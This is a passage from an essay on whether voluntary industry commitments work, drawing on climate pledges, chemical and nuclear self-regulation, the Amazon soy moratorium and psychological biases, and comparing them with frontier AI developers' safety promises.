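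A laboratory experiment can avoid selection bias because the researchers decide who gets the chance to make a pledge. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested pledges, fines for missing them and evaluation by other participants, separately and together. They found that the voluntary agreements did not reduce emissions. This result is a useful check on Han and colleagues' model, in which pledges with penalties worked well, although people playing for small sums in a laboratory may not behave like company directors.

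### What happens to a company that misses its target

Governments and trade associations organised most of those programmes, but companies now more often set their own targets. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies worldwide that had emissions targets ending in 2020 and together produced about 5 percent of global emissions. The study included only targets that lasted more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

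| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair is one of the 320. In 2020, the airline's financial statements didn't mention its old target, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

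Some companies dropped a target because they had replaced it with a more ambitious one. On average, the companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But when the target was for an absolute cut in emissions, Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from the company's disclosed emissions, and 63.2 percent of those companies would have missed it. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies (28 percent) would have missed their targets, including those that admitted it. That is more than three times the share that admitted it.

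The pandemic doesn't explain the disappearances, since only 15 percent of them happened in 2020. The companies that missed their targets also hadn't set unusually ambitious ones.

The failures drew almost no attention. The press covered three of them and none of the targets that disappeared. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure.

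Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to missed targets in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet when companies announced the targets, their media coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings rose.

The three exceptions were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three had acknowledged the failure in their own reports, and the press reported it. Around the time of the coverage, FedEx shares fell by about 4 percent and Kraft Heinz shares by about 6 percent relative to what the market would predict. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest a bad incentive, since a company that had quietly deleted its target would have avoided the coverage.

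Companies' actual record is probably somewhat worse than these figures. Companies with 2020 targets already had better environmental performance than others that reported to the same database, the data are self-reported, and the sample leaves out companies that stopped reporting altogether. Meeting a target also isn't evidence that the target changed anything, as the example of the German cement industry shows. More encouragingly, companies whose emissions received more media coverage met their targets more often and dropped them less often.

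### When the promise became expensive

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 under United Nations sponsorship, pledged to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets, as MIT Sloan explains. A bank could keep that pledge by lending less to polluting companies or by pressing its borrowers to pollute less.

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez, 2024) looked for both effects in European credit registries, which are official records of bank loans. Banks with net-zero commitments didn't reduce lending to the sectors they had targeted or increase financing for renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely than others to set climate targets or cut emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

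In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues found that the largest banks and those with the most exposure to polluting industries were more likely to make commitments. Those banks had the most to gain from looking greener, and committing did raise their environmental and social ratings. They also found that committed banks cut credit to the sectors they had targeted, but their lending changed no differently from other banks' lending. Without a comparison group, the researchers could have mistaken the cut for an effect of the commitment.

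*Walking the Talk* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of banks in poorer countries. It draws on a survey of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. The commitments may have caused these differences, but banks that already cared about the environment would also be more likely to sign.

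The alliance was supposed to hold its members to their promise to reach a goal by 2050, but it lasted less than five years. The six largest American banks left in December 2024 and January 2025, as Republican politicians attacked climate alliances and Donald Trump prepared to return to office. The remaining members voted to close it in October 2025.

BP made a more specific promise and retreated from it in stages. In 2020 it said it would cut oil and gas production by 40 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. Oil and gas prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in February 2023 BP reduced the promised cut to 25 percent. In February 2025, under pressure from investors over its weak share price, it abandoned the cut and planned to increase production. BP announced each change, so it misled nobody about its current plans, but anyone who had counted on lower production in 2030 had relied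 on a target that BP could change whenever oil became more profitable.

A company may retreat from a promise like this even if it understands the danger. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared later temperatures with forecasts that Exxon's own scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003. They judged 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts accurate. On average, the scientists predicted warming of about 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade, in line with independent research at the time. In public, Exxon emphasised how uncertain climate science was. Exxon broke no commitment, since it hadn't promised to cut production, but the contrast between its forecasts and its public statements is a reason for governments to want a company's internal risk assessments as well as its public ones.

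### The Amazon soy moratorium

The best evidence for voluntary commitments comes from the soy trade. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign linked soybeans to the destruction of the Amazon, the traders that bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy agreed not to buy any from newly cleared land there. Under the agreement's later terms, they would not buy or finance soy from land cleared after July 2008.

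The agreement was unusually easy to enforce. Satellite images showed deforestation, and government registries showed which farm the land belonged to. Traders then had to block purchases from that farm, and independent auditors checked the traders' supplier lists every year, according to MarketBeat. A farmer who cleared forest lost access to nearly all the main buyers, even for soy grown elsewhere on the farm.

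*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the agreement, nearly a third of soy expansion in the Amazon directly replaced forest. Afterwards that share fell almost to zero, while the area planted with soy more than tripled because farmers expanded onto land that was already clear. Researchers estimate that over its first ten years, the agreement reduced deforestation in areas at risk from soy by 35 percent, saving 1.8 million hectares.

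Selection bias is less of a problem here, because nearly all the traders joined and the researchers measured forest loss across whole areas. But Brazil was also strengthening its environmental policies in those years, so other explanations remain possible. Some of the pressure to clear land may also have moved to the Cerrado, the savanna next to the Amazon. Two of the researchers work for Greenpeace and WWF, which helped run the agreement, and WWF's Swiss branch funded the research. Even after a generous reduction to allow for these problems, the effect is far larger than the roughly 5 percent that Morgenstern and Pizer found for energy programmes.

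The moratorium also cost the traders relatively little. Farmers had plenty of cleared land to use, and Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference in soy prices between areas inside and outside the agreement. Traders protected their reputations and access to European buyers, while the farmers who wanted to clear forest bore most of the cost.

Mato Grosso and other soy-growing states then passed laws that denied tax incentives to companies whose environmental standards went beyond the legal minimum. In August 2025 CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against two trade associations and 30 trading companies over the Soy Moratorium. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) reports that the vegetable oil industry's association announced its withdrawal on 5 January 2026, which released companies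 such as Bunge and Cargill from the nearly 20-year-old agreement.

Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the moratorium on 12 August 2026, and MLex's *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reports that the competition authority dropped its case soon afterwards. But the court also upheld the state laws that penalise companies for taking part. By then every trader had left, according to The Brazilian Report's *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left*.

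Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the agreement to cause 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over the next decade, give or take 0.67 million. The soy farmers' association disputes this. *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* (Bouças, 2026) reports its argument that deforestation alerts fell by 37.5 percent between August 2025 and May 2026, while the agreement was breaking down. That is a good reason not to blame all deforestation on the traders, but ten months of alerts can't settle a ten-year forecast. Farmers may also wait to see whether the new rules last before they clear more land.

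### How far the comparison with AI holds

Climate commitments are easier to check than AI commitments, partly because emissions are measured in the same unit for every company. Jiang and colleagues could therefore calculate whether a company had missed a target it no longer mentioned. Soy traders could also identify an offending farm without asking the farmer. AI risk has no common unit, and Wang and colleagues' two scorers often disagreed about whether a company had kept its White House commitments. A developer can even appear to have reduced a risk by running easier tests that fail to detect it.

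Outsiders can check whether AI companies keep some promises, such as publishing a safety report before releasing a model. But companies may then focus on whatever outsiders check. Carmakers, for example, improved their cars' emissions more on the official test than on the road.

A partly kept climate promise also does some good. The European carmakers delivered about 70 percent of the cut they had promised, and so about 70 percent of the climate benefit. A developer that puts 70 percent of its promised security measures in place may get less than 70 percent of the protection, because a thief needs only one way in to steal the model weights.

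The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Journalists couldn't follow 1,041 companies, and they reported on just three of the 88 admitted failures. They can follow the six signatories of the White House Accord much more closely, and Jiang and colleagues' finding about media coverage suggests that this attention helps. The soy moratorium also worked partly because a few traders controlled most of the market. However, a single developer outside an AI agreement might build the system that the others had agreed to delay, whereas a trader outside the moratorium could undo only part of its effect.

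AI also changes much faster than car design. The carmakers made their promise in 1998, observers knew by 2006 that they would fail, and the binding limit began to apply in 2012. If it also took 14 years to replace a voluntary AI commitment with a binding rule, companies would release many generations of models in the meantime. The White House Accord came 38 months after the first White House commitments. Thirty-eight months after their promise, the carmakers were still about two years from their first interim target.

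One benefit of the speed of AI development is that promises come due sooner. Most executives who promise net-zero emissions by 2050 will have retired by then, but a chief executive who promises to test the next AI model will probably still be in charge when the company releases it. Breaking that promise can then affect how much people trust the next one.

The most hopeful difference is that an AI accident may hurt the company that causes it, whereas no single company suffers much from the warming its own emissions cause. The 33/50 programme offers some support for the idea that this difference matters. Morgenstern and Pizer suggest that it outperformed the energy programmes partly because toxic chemicals can quickly and directly harm people near the factory. But the size of the programme's effect is disputed, which limits how much the comparison can show.

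This incentive depends on whether investigators can trace the harm to the developer. They probably could if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and left records of its activity. But if someone used a model's advice to start an epidemic, investigators might never learn which model it was, or even that the person had used one.

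## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

A toxic leak or a reactor accident is usually easy to trace to the company responsible, and it can hurt the whole industry. After a disaster, the American nuclear and chemical industries each set up a scheme to police their own members. The nuclear scheme seems to have made plants safer, but members of the chemical scheme polluted more than comparable companies.

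### Chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's own polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to protect its reputation. Industries often turn to self-regulation in these circumstances. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found these codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or short of self-control.

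In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities for companies to carry out, but not how much pollution to cut. A company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members but had never done so by the time of the study, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

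King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, some of which belonged to Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. They predicted each plant's toxic emissions from its size and line of business, then compared its actual emissions with the prediction. In 1990 the program's members were dirtier than similar companies, and over the next six years they improved more slowly.

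The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. But that test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. Meanwhile, the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half, so a typical member could truthfully report great progress under Responsible Care.

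Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, dealt with selection bias more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods relies on companies joining Responsible Care as a whole rather than plant by plant. If officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, but that pressure shouldn't directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The researchers could therefore use the pressure on a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase equals about four years of reductions.

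The size of that effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee, and only in some of its calculations. The method also assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey doesn't make it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. Still, neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

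King and Lenox suggest that the safety programme could make pollution worse because membership made good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. After an accident, a member could cite the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. The government may also have relaxed its oversight. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief*, Li and Khanna (2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower.

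Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, which would still have avoided about $180 million in losses a year.

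The likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours. A code that spreads good practice helps a company that already wants to avoid accidents, but it is much less effective when the company would have to spend money to protect others.

### Adding outside auditors

The obvious remedy was to stop letting members assess themselves. King and Lenox had hoped that third-party checks would help separate clean companies from dirty ones. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to their findings by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, the association required every member to have outside auditors certify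 its management system.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small improvement, but probably not a large one.

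The auditors certified that a company had procedures for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress towards them. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with orderly procedures and a heavily polluting plant could pass. King has since written, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report said his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The studies of certification provide little support for that claim on emissions or accidents.

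### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Before 1979, many American utility executives saw nuclear plants as much like coal or gas plants. They watched output and left the difficult daily work to others in the company, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. That year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects its members' plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history, describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since one badly run plant could threaten them all.

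The best short account of how INPO works is *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential commission that wanted to know whether oil companies could copy INPO's approach. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that INPO inspected each of 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, at least once every two years. A team had about 20 people. About a third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, then two weeks on site watching people work and assessing how operators handled simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

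INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A plant graded 5 had to shut down, though none had received that grade since the late 1980s.

Poorly rated plants faced embarrassment and higher premiums from the utilities' mutual insurance company, which based them partly on INPO's grades. The insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried the second option. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, carried out its own inspections, and INPO told the NRC about serious problems it found at plants.

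INPO used this power at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep at work. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a restart plan, which a panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs.

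Over three decades the nuclear industry greatly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns, and its collective radiation accident rate fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO probably deserves some credit, but nobody can say how much, because all the utilities joined, leaving no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. In this respect, the evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, whose members could be compared with hundreds of non-members.

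The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and questions whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial. INPO also doesn't publish the grades it gives plants. This secrecy may make plant managers more candid with inspectors, but it leaves the public dependent on the NRC for information about plant safety.

Nuclear utilities had the unusual advantage of barely competing with one another. Government regulation limited competition in electricity, so a utility that closed a reactor for an extra month of repairs had little reason to fear losing customers to a rival. Sharing information was also easy, because the plants used a small number of known designs and a utility lost little by letting an engineer from another company see how it ran its plant.

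The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, since they use more varied technology and guard it from competitors. It also insisted that any new safety body stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry and had opposed stronger safety rules. Responsible Care lacked this separation, because it was run by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which existed partly to protect its members from regulation. King and Lenox note that a trade association can defend its industry's reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

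The commission viewed Responsible Care more favorably than King and Lenox did. It cites research in which executives of leading chemical companies pressed laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes. That pressure may well have been real, but it was based on companies' assessments of themselves, whereas utility executives saw grades from inspectors who had spent two weeks in the plant.

### The same utility, with and without a regulator

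Electric utilities also made a promise about coal ash, the toxic waste left over from burning coal. After political opposition blocked federal and state rules on the ash, the utilities that had opposed the rules relied on a voluntary action plan instead, and the US Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash onto nearby land and into rivers.

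The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that also ran nuclear plants. INPO and the government both inspected its reactors, but under the voluntary plan neither the industry nor the government inspected its ash. The collapse makes it harder to attribute the nuclear record simply to utilities being careful organisations, though one case can't prove that the missing oversight caused the dam to fail.

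The oil spill commission gives a similar example from finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, began a voluntary programme that left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

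### England's Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies and other organisations in England chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. By April 2015, 781 organisations had signed up. They wrote plans for meeting their pledges and were supposed to report on them every year.

Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England*, tried to measure how much of the companies' work was due to the Deal. They had no comparison group, so they read the companies' plans for signs that the work had begun before the pledge. They gave credit for a promise to add 10 percent more vegetables to dishes by a given date, but not for calorie reductions that a company said it had been making for years. Two researchers rated each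 plan separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

The researchers judged that 37 percent of the actions were clearly already under way and another 37 percent possibly were. That leaves about a quarter that could plainly have come from the Deal. The true share may be lower, because the researchers took companies' plans at face value. On the other hand, the plans don't show whether companies would have stopped or slowed their existing work without the pledge.

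The pledges also left out the measures most likely to improve diets, such as changing food prices, restricting marketing and cutting sugar. One popular pledge was to print calorie counts on menus, but the stronger reviews of the evidence found that this doesn't reduce the calories people order overall. Progress reports were so patchy that Knai and colleagues struggled to tell what companies had done. On the government's website, an organisation's 2014 report replaced its 2013 one. Susan Jebb, the Oxford professor who chaired the Deal's food network, welcomed the evaluation and remained optimistic about what the Deal could achieve, according to Just Food.

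An earlier British programme on salt, also voluntary, did better. In the early 2000s the Food Standards Agency, a government body, combined a public awareness campaign with agreements under which companies reduced the salt in their products. Average salt intake fell by 16 percent. The campaign may have caused some of the fall, but the programme had one aim that officials could measure, and companies could meet it by changing their recipes, whether or not customers read the labels.

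### When chief executives promise to serve everyone

A promise can be too broad to break. In August 2019 the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, committing to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The Roundtable's previous statement had put shareholders first.

The law professors Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies which person or body had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board of directors had (*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, 2020). Boards normally vote on major changes of direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the executives didn't expect the statement to change how they treated anyone.

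The Roundtable had said that the old wording no longer described how its members were trying to run their companies. By that account, the boards had nothing new to approve. This explanation supports the executives' sincerity, but it also means that the statement promised no additional benefit. The economist Colin Mayer argued instead that the real task is to give companies a purpose that binds them, and that setting shareholders against everyone else is a mistake. Even if he is right, the Roundtable statement was not binding.

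Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found that signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than other companies in the same industries, and had spent more on lobbying. This suggests that a government shouldn't treat a signature as a sign of good character, although famous companies may attract more inspections, and a poor record before signing doesn't prove that a promise is empty. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were also more likely to belong to Responsible Care.

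### What the successful schemes had in common

Responsible Care, INPO and the Responsibility Deal differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate a single cause. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, had a better chance because they studied many American industrial plants under one law, the Clean Air Act, between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had committed to police their own compliance were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor history of compliance.

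Short and Toffel also found that plants followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that signs because an official is about to fine it may do just enough to satisfy the official, as a company does in the pre-emption model of Maxwell and colleagues. Steady inspection of everyone therefore seems more useful than a threat aimed at getting a signature. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020) reviewed research on how companies respond to environmental pressure and similarly found that mandatory rules generally did more to improve performance, and that voluntary schemes worked better alongside those rules than in place of them.

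A shared reputation is not enough to make self-regulation work. It gives companies a reason to start a scheme, but *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) points out that it also invites free riding, because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, suggests that willing companies may keep to a code only if somebody forces the unwilling minority to follow it too.

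The table rates each scheme on five conditions. "Shared fate" means one company's failure would seriously hurt the others, and "regulatory threat" includes a regulator that is already active. The ratings are judgements.

| Scheme | Shared fate | Monitoring | Sanctions | Regulatory threat | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Strong | Strong: peer inspections | Strong: grades, premiums, referral to the NRC | Strong | Partial: shutdowns and radiation, but not the risk of a meltdown |
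| Responsible Care, 1990s | Strong | Weak: self-assessment | Weak: no expulsions | Partial | Partial: emissions data, but no target |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Strong | Partial: audits of management systems | Partial: members must be certified | Partial | Partial: emissions data, but no target |
| Responsibility Deal | Weak | Weak: patchy self-reports | None | Weak | Varied by pledge |
| Business Roundtable statement | Weak | None | None | Weak | None |
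| European carmakers' agreement | Partial | Strong: official emissions data | None for a single company | Strong | Strong |
| Amazon soy moratorium | Strong | Strong: satellites and audits | Strong: loss of buyers | Partial | Strong |
| Frontier AI, autumn 2026 | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |

The two schemes with the best results, INPO and the soy moratorium, are the only ones with both strong monitoring and strong sanctions. The carmakers had good data and faced a serious threat of regulation, but no individual company could be penalized until there was a law. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since soy producers had cheap alternatives to clearing forest and INPO's members had little competition.

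Frontier AI doesn't fully meet any of the five conditions. It probably comes closest on shared fate, because a disaster caused by one developer's model would damage public trust in all developers and could lead to strict laws for all of them. But a developer can also gain customers when a rival has problems. Nuclear utilities had little to gain from each other's problems, and even they behaved like separate baronies, as industry officials put it to Rees, until they saw from Three Mile Island how much they depended on one another.

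The White House Accord provides partial monitoring through outside audits. Their effect will depend heavily on what the auditors examine, since certifying chemical companies' management systems had no detectable effect. An auditor who only confirms that a developer has a safety framework and a committee to review it would be repeating Responsible Care's approach. Under INPO's method, auditors would watch the developer test a model and respond to a simulated theft of its weights. The people best qualified to do this are employed by rival developers, which would make the arrangement much harder than it was for utilities running similar reactors.

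Sanctions in the AI industry are weak, because no industry body can do to a developer what INPO and its partners did to Philadelphia Electric. The regulatory threat is stronger in the European Union, where the AI Act already imposes legal duties, than in the United States, where no agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors.

AI developers may be able to work around the lack of a measurable outcome as INPO did. It tracked problems that tend to be more common in badly run plants, such as emergency shutdowns and safety system failures, rather than measuring the chance of a meltdown directly. Developers could record how often outsiders get past a model's safeguards, how many security breaches they suffer and how long they take to fix each one. These numbers would be useful only if someone other than the developer could check them, because a company can reduce its count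 of security breaches by looking less hard for them.

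## Which psychological biases weaken a sincere promise?

When a company looks less hard for security breaches, its staff may honestly believe they have looked hard enough. Safety frameworks leave many such judgements to the company, including whether a model is near a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. People who intend to keep a promise can therefore break it by sincerely deciding that it doesn't apply yet.

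### Reading the evidence in one's own favour

Self-serving bias is people's tendency to sincerely judge what benefits them to be fair or true. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the best-known experiments on this bias, which used a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Researchers randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant and gave both sides the same case file. Each person predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the two sides tried to settle.

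Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did. When people learned their role before reading the file, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard, so the bias seems to arise mostly while people read the evidence. In a related experiment, asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the failure rate from 35 to 4 percent. The bias also appears outside the laboratory. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards disagreed about which neighbouring districts offered a fair comparison.

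A developer's safety team reads its test results much as those plaintiffs read the case file, because it already knows that a finding of "dangerous" would delay the launch. The experiments suggest two easy precautions. Before running the tests, the team can write down which results would count as dangerous. Before deciding whether the model is over the threshold, it can list the reasons for thinking it is.

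Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five difficult cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved 29 percent of the accounts, and those working for the investor approved 21 percent. Age and experience made no difference. The effect is modest, and a second measure of the auditors' judgement showed no significant gap, but the auditors were only imagining that a client had hired them.

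In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues asked members of the public to advise the buyer or the seller of a company. The advisers then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to the $14 million that independent experts had put on the company. In the first experiment, sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation. Advisers on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring their client, were biased too. The second experiment repeated the first and found a smaller gap, $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

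Being on the developer's side may bias a safety evaluator more than their salary does. An evaluator who has spent months helping to prepare a model for release may favour releasing it even if they own no shares in the company. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call a related process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Anthropic has described pressure on its own judgements about thresholds.

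Bias can also affect the rules a profession writes for itself. According to Carnegie Mellon University, research on this began when Loewenstein heard objections to a hospital's conflict of interest policy and wondered whether they would sound ridiculous if the policy covered another field. His team found motivated bias among medical professionals and stronger bias among financial planners. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so they may set a convenient threshold in good faith long before anyone has to apply it.

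### Why a future pause is easy to promise

An if-then commitment depends on forecasts of when a model will become dangerous and when the safeguards will be ready. People are often too confident in forecasts like these. In the repeat experiment by Moore and colleagues, advisers could bet on the accuracy of their own valuations. Only 57 percent made the right choice about whether to bet, not significantly better than chance. A developer that can't tell its good risk estimates from its bad ones may set too small a buffer below the threshold.

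The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, even when similar work has taken longer before. In 1994 Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even if everything went badly, they expected to take only 49 days on average. Researchers have since found the same optimism in many other kinds of work, although people sometimes overestimate how long very short tasks will take.

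If a security team expects to finish its safeguards in six months and overruns by the same proportion as the students, it will take nearly ten. The developer may have promised in good faith that the safeguards would be ready before the model. When they aren't, the developer has to choose between waiting four months and deciding that the unfinished safeguards are adequate.

Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, makes that wait harder to accept. Suppose a pause would cost a company 10 and prevent harm that the company values at 14 a year later. A manager with present bias counts everything in the future at 60 percent of its value. A year before the pause, the manager counts the cost as 6 and the benefit as 8.4, and so promises to pause. When the day comes, the cost is immediate and counts as the full 10, while the benefit is still a year away and counts as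 8.4. The manager now wants to cancel the pause, even though only the date has changed.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger tested for present bias in 2015 by asking people to divide tedious tasks between an earlier and a later day. When the earlier day arrived and people could choose again, they gave it about 9 percent less work than they had planned. The same researchers found very little present bias in choices about money, as had several earlier studies, so the bias may be weak when a company is only comparing sums of money. It may be stronger for the unpleasant parts of a pause, such as telling staff and investors that the launch is off. People who showed more present bias were also more willing to bind themselves in advance. A developer that sincerely means to pause has the same reason to want a commitment it can't easily revise.

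Moral licensing is a less certain danger. According to this theory, people who have recently done something good feel freer to do something bad, so a developer that has just paid for a large safety project might feel entitled to skip a test. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported in 2009 that students who had written about themselves in flattering words gave about $1 to charity, while those who had used unflattering words gave more than $5. The study had only 46 participants, and Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg failed in three attempts to reproduce the effect. Their later review of 91 studies found a modest effect on average, but Kuper and Bott calculated that correcting for unpublished failures could shrink it almost to nothing.

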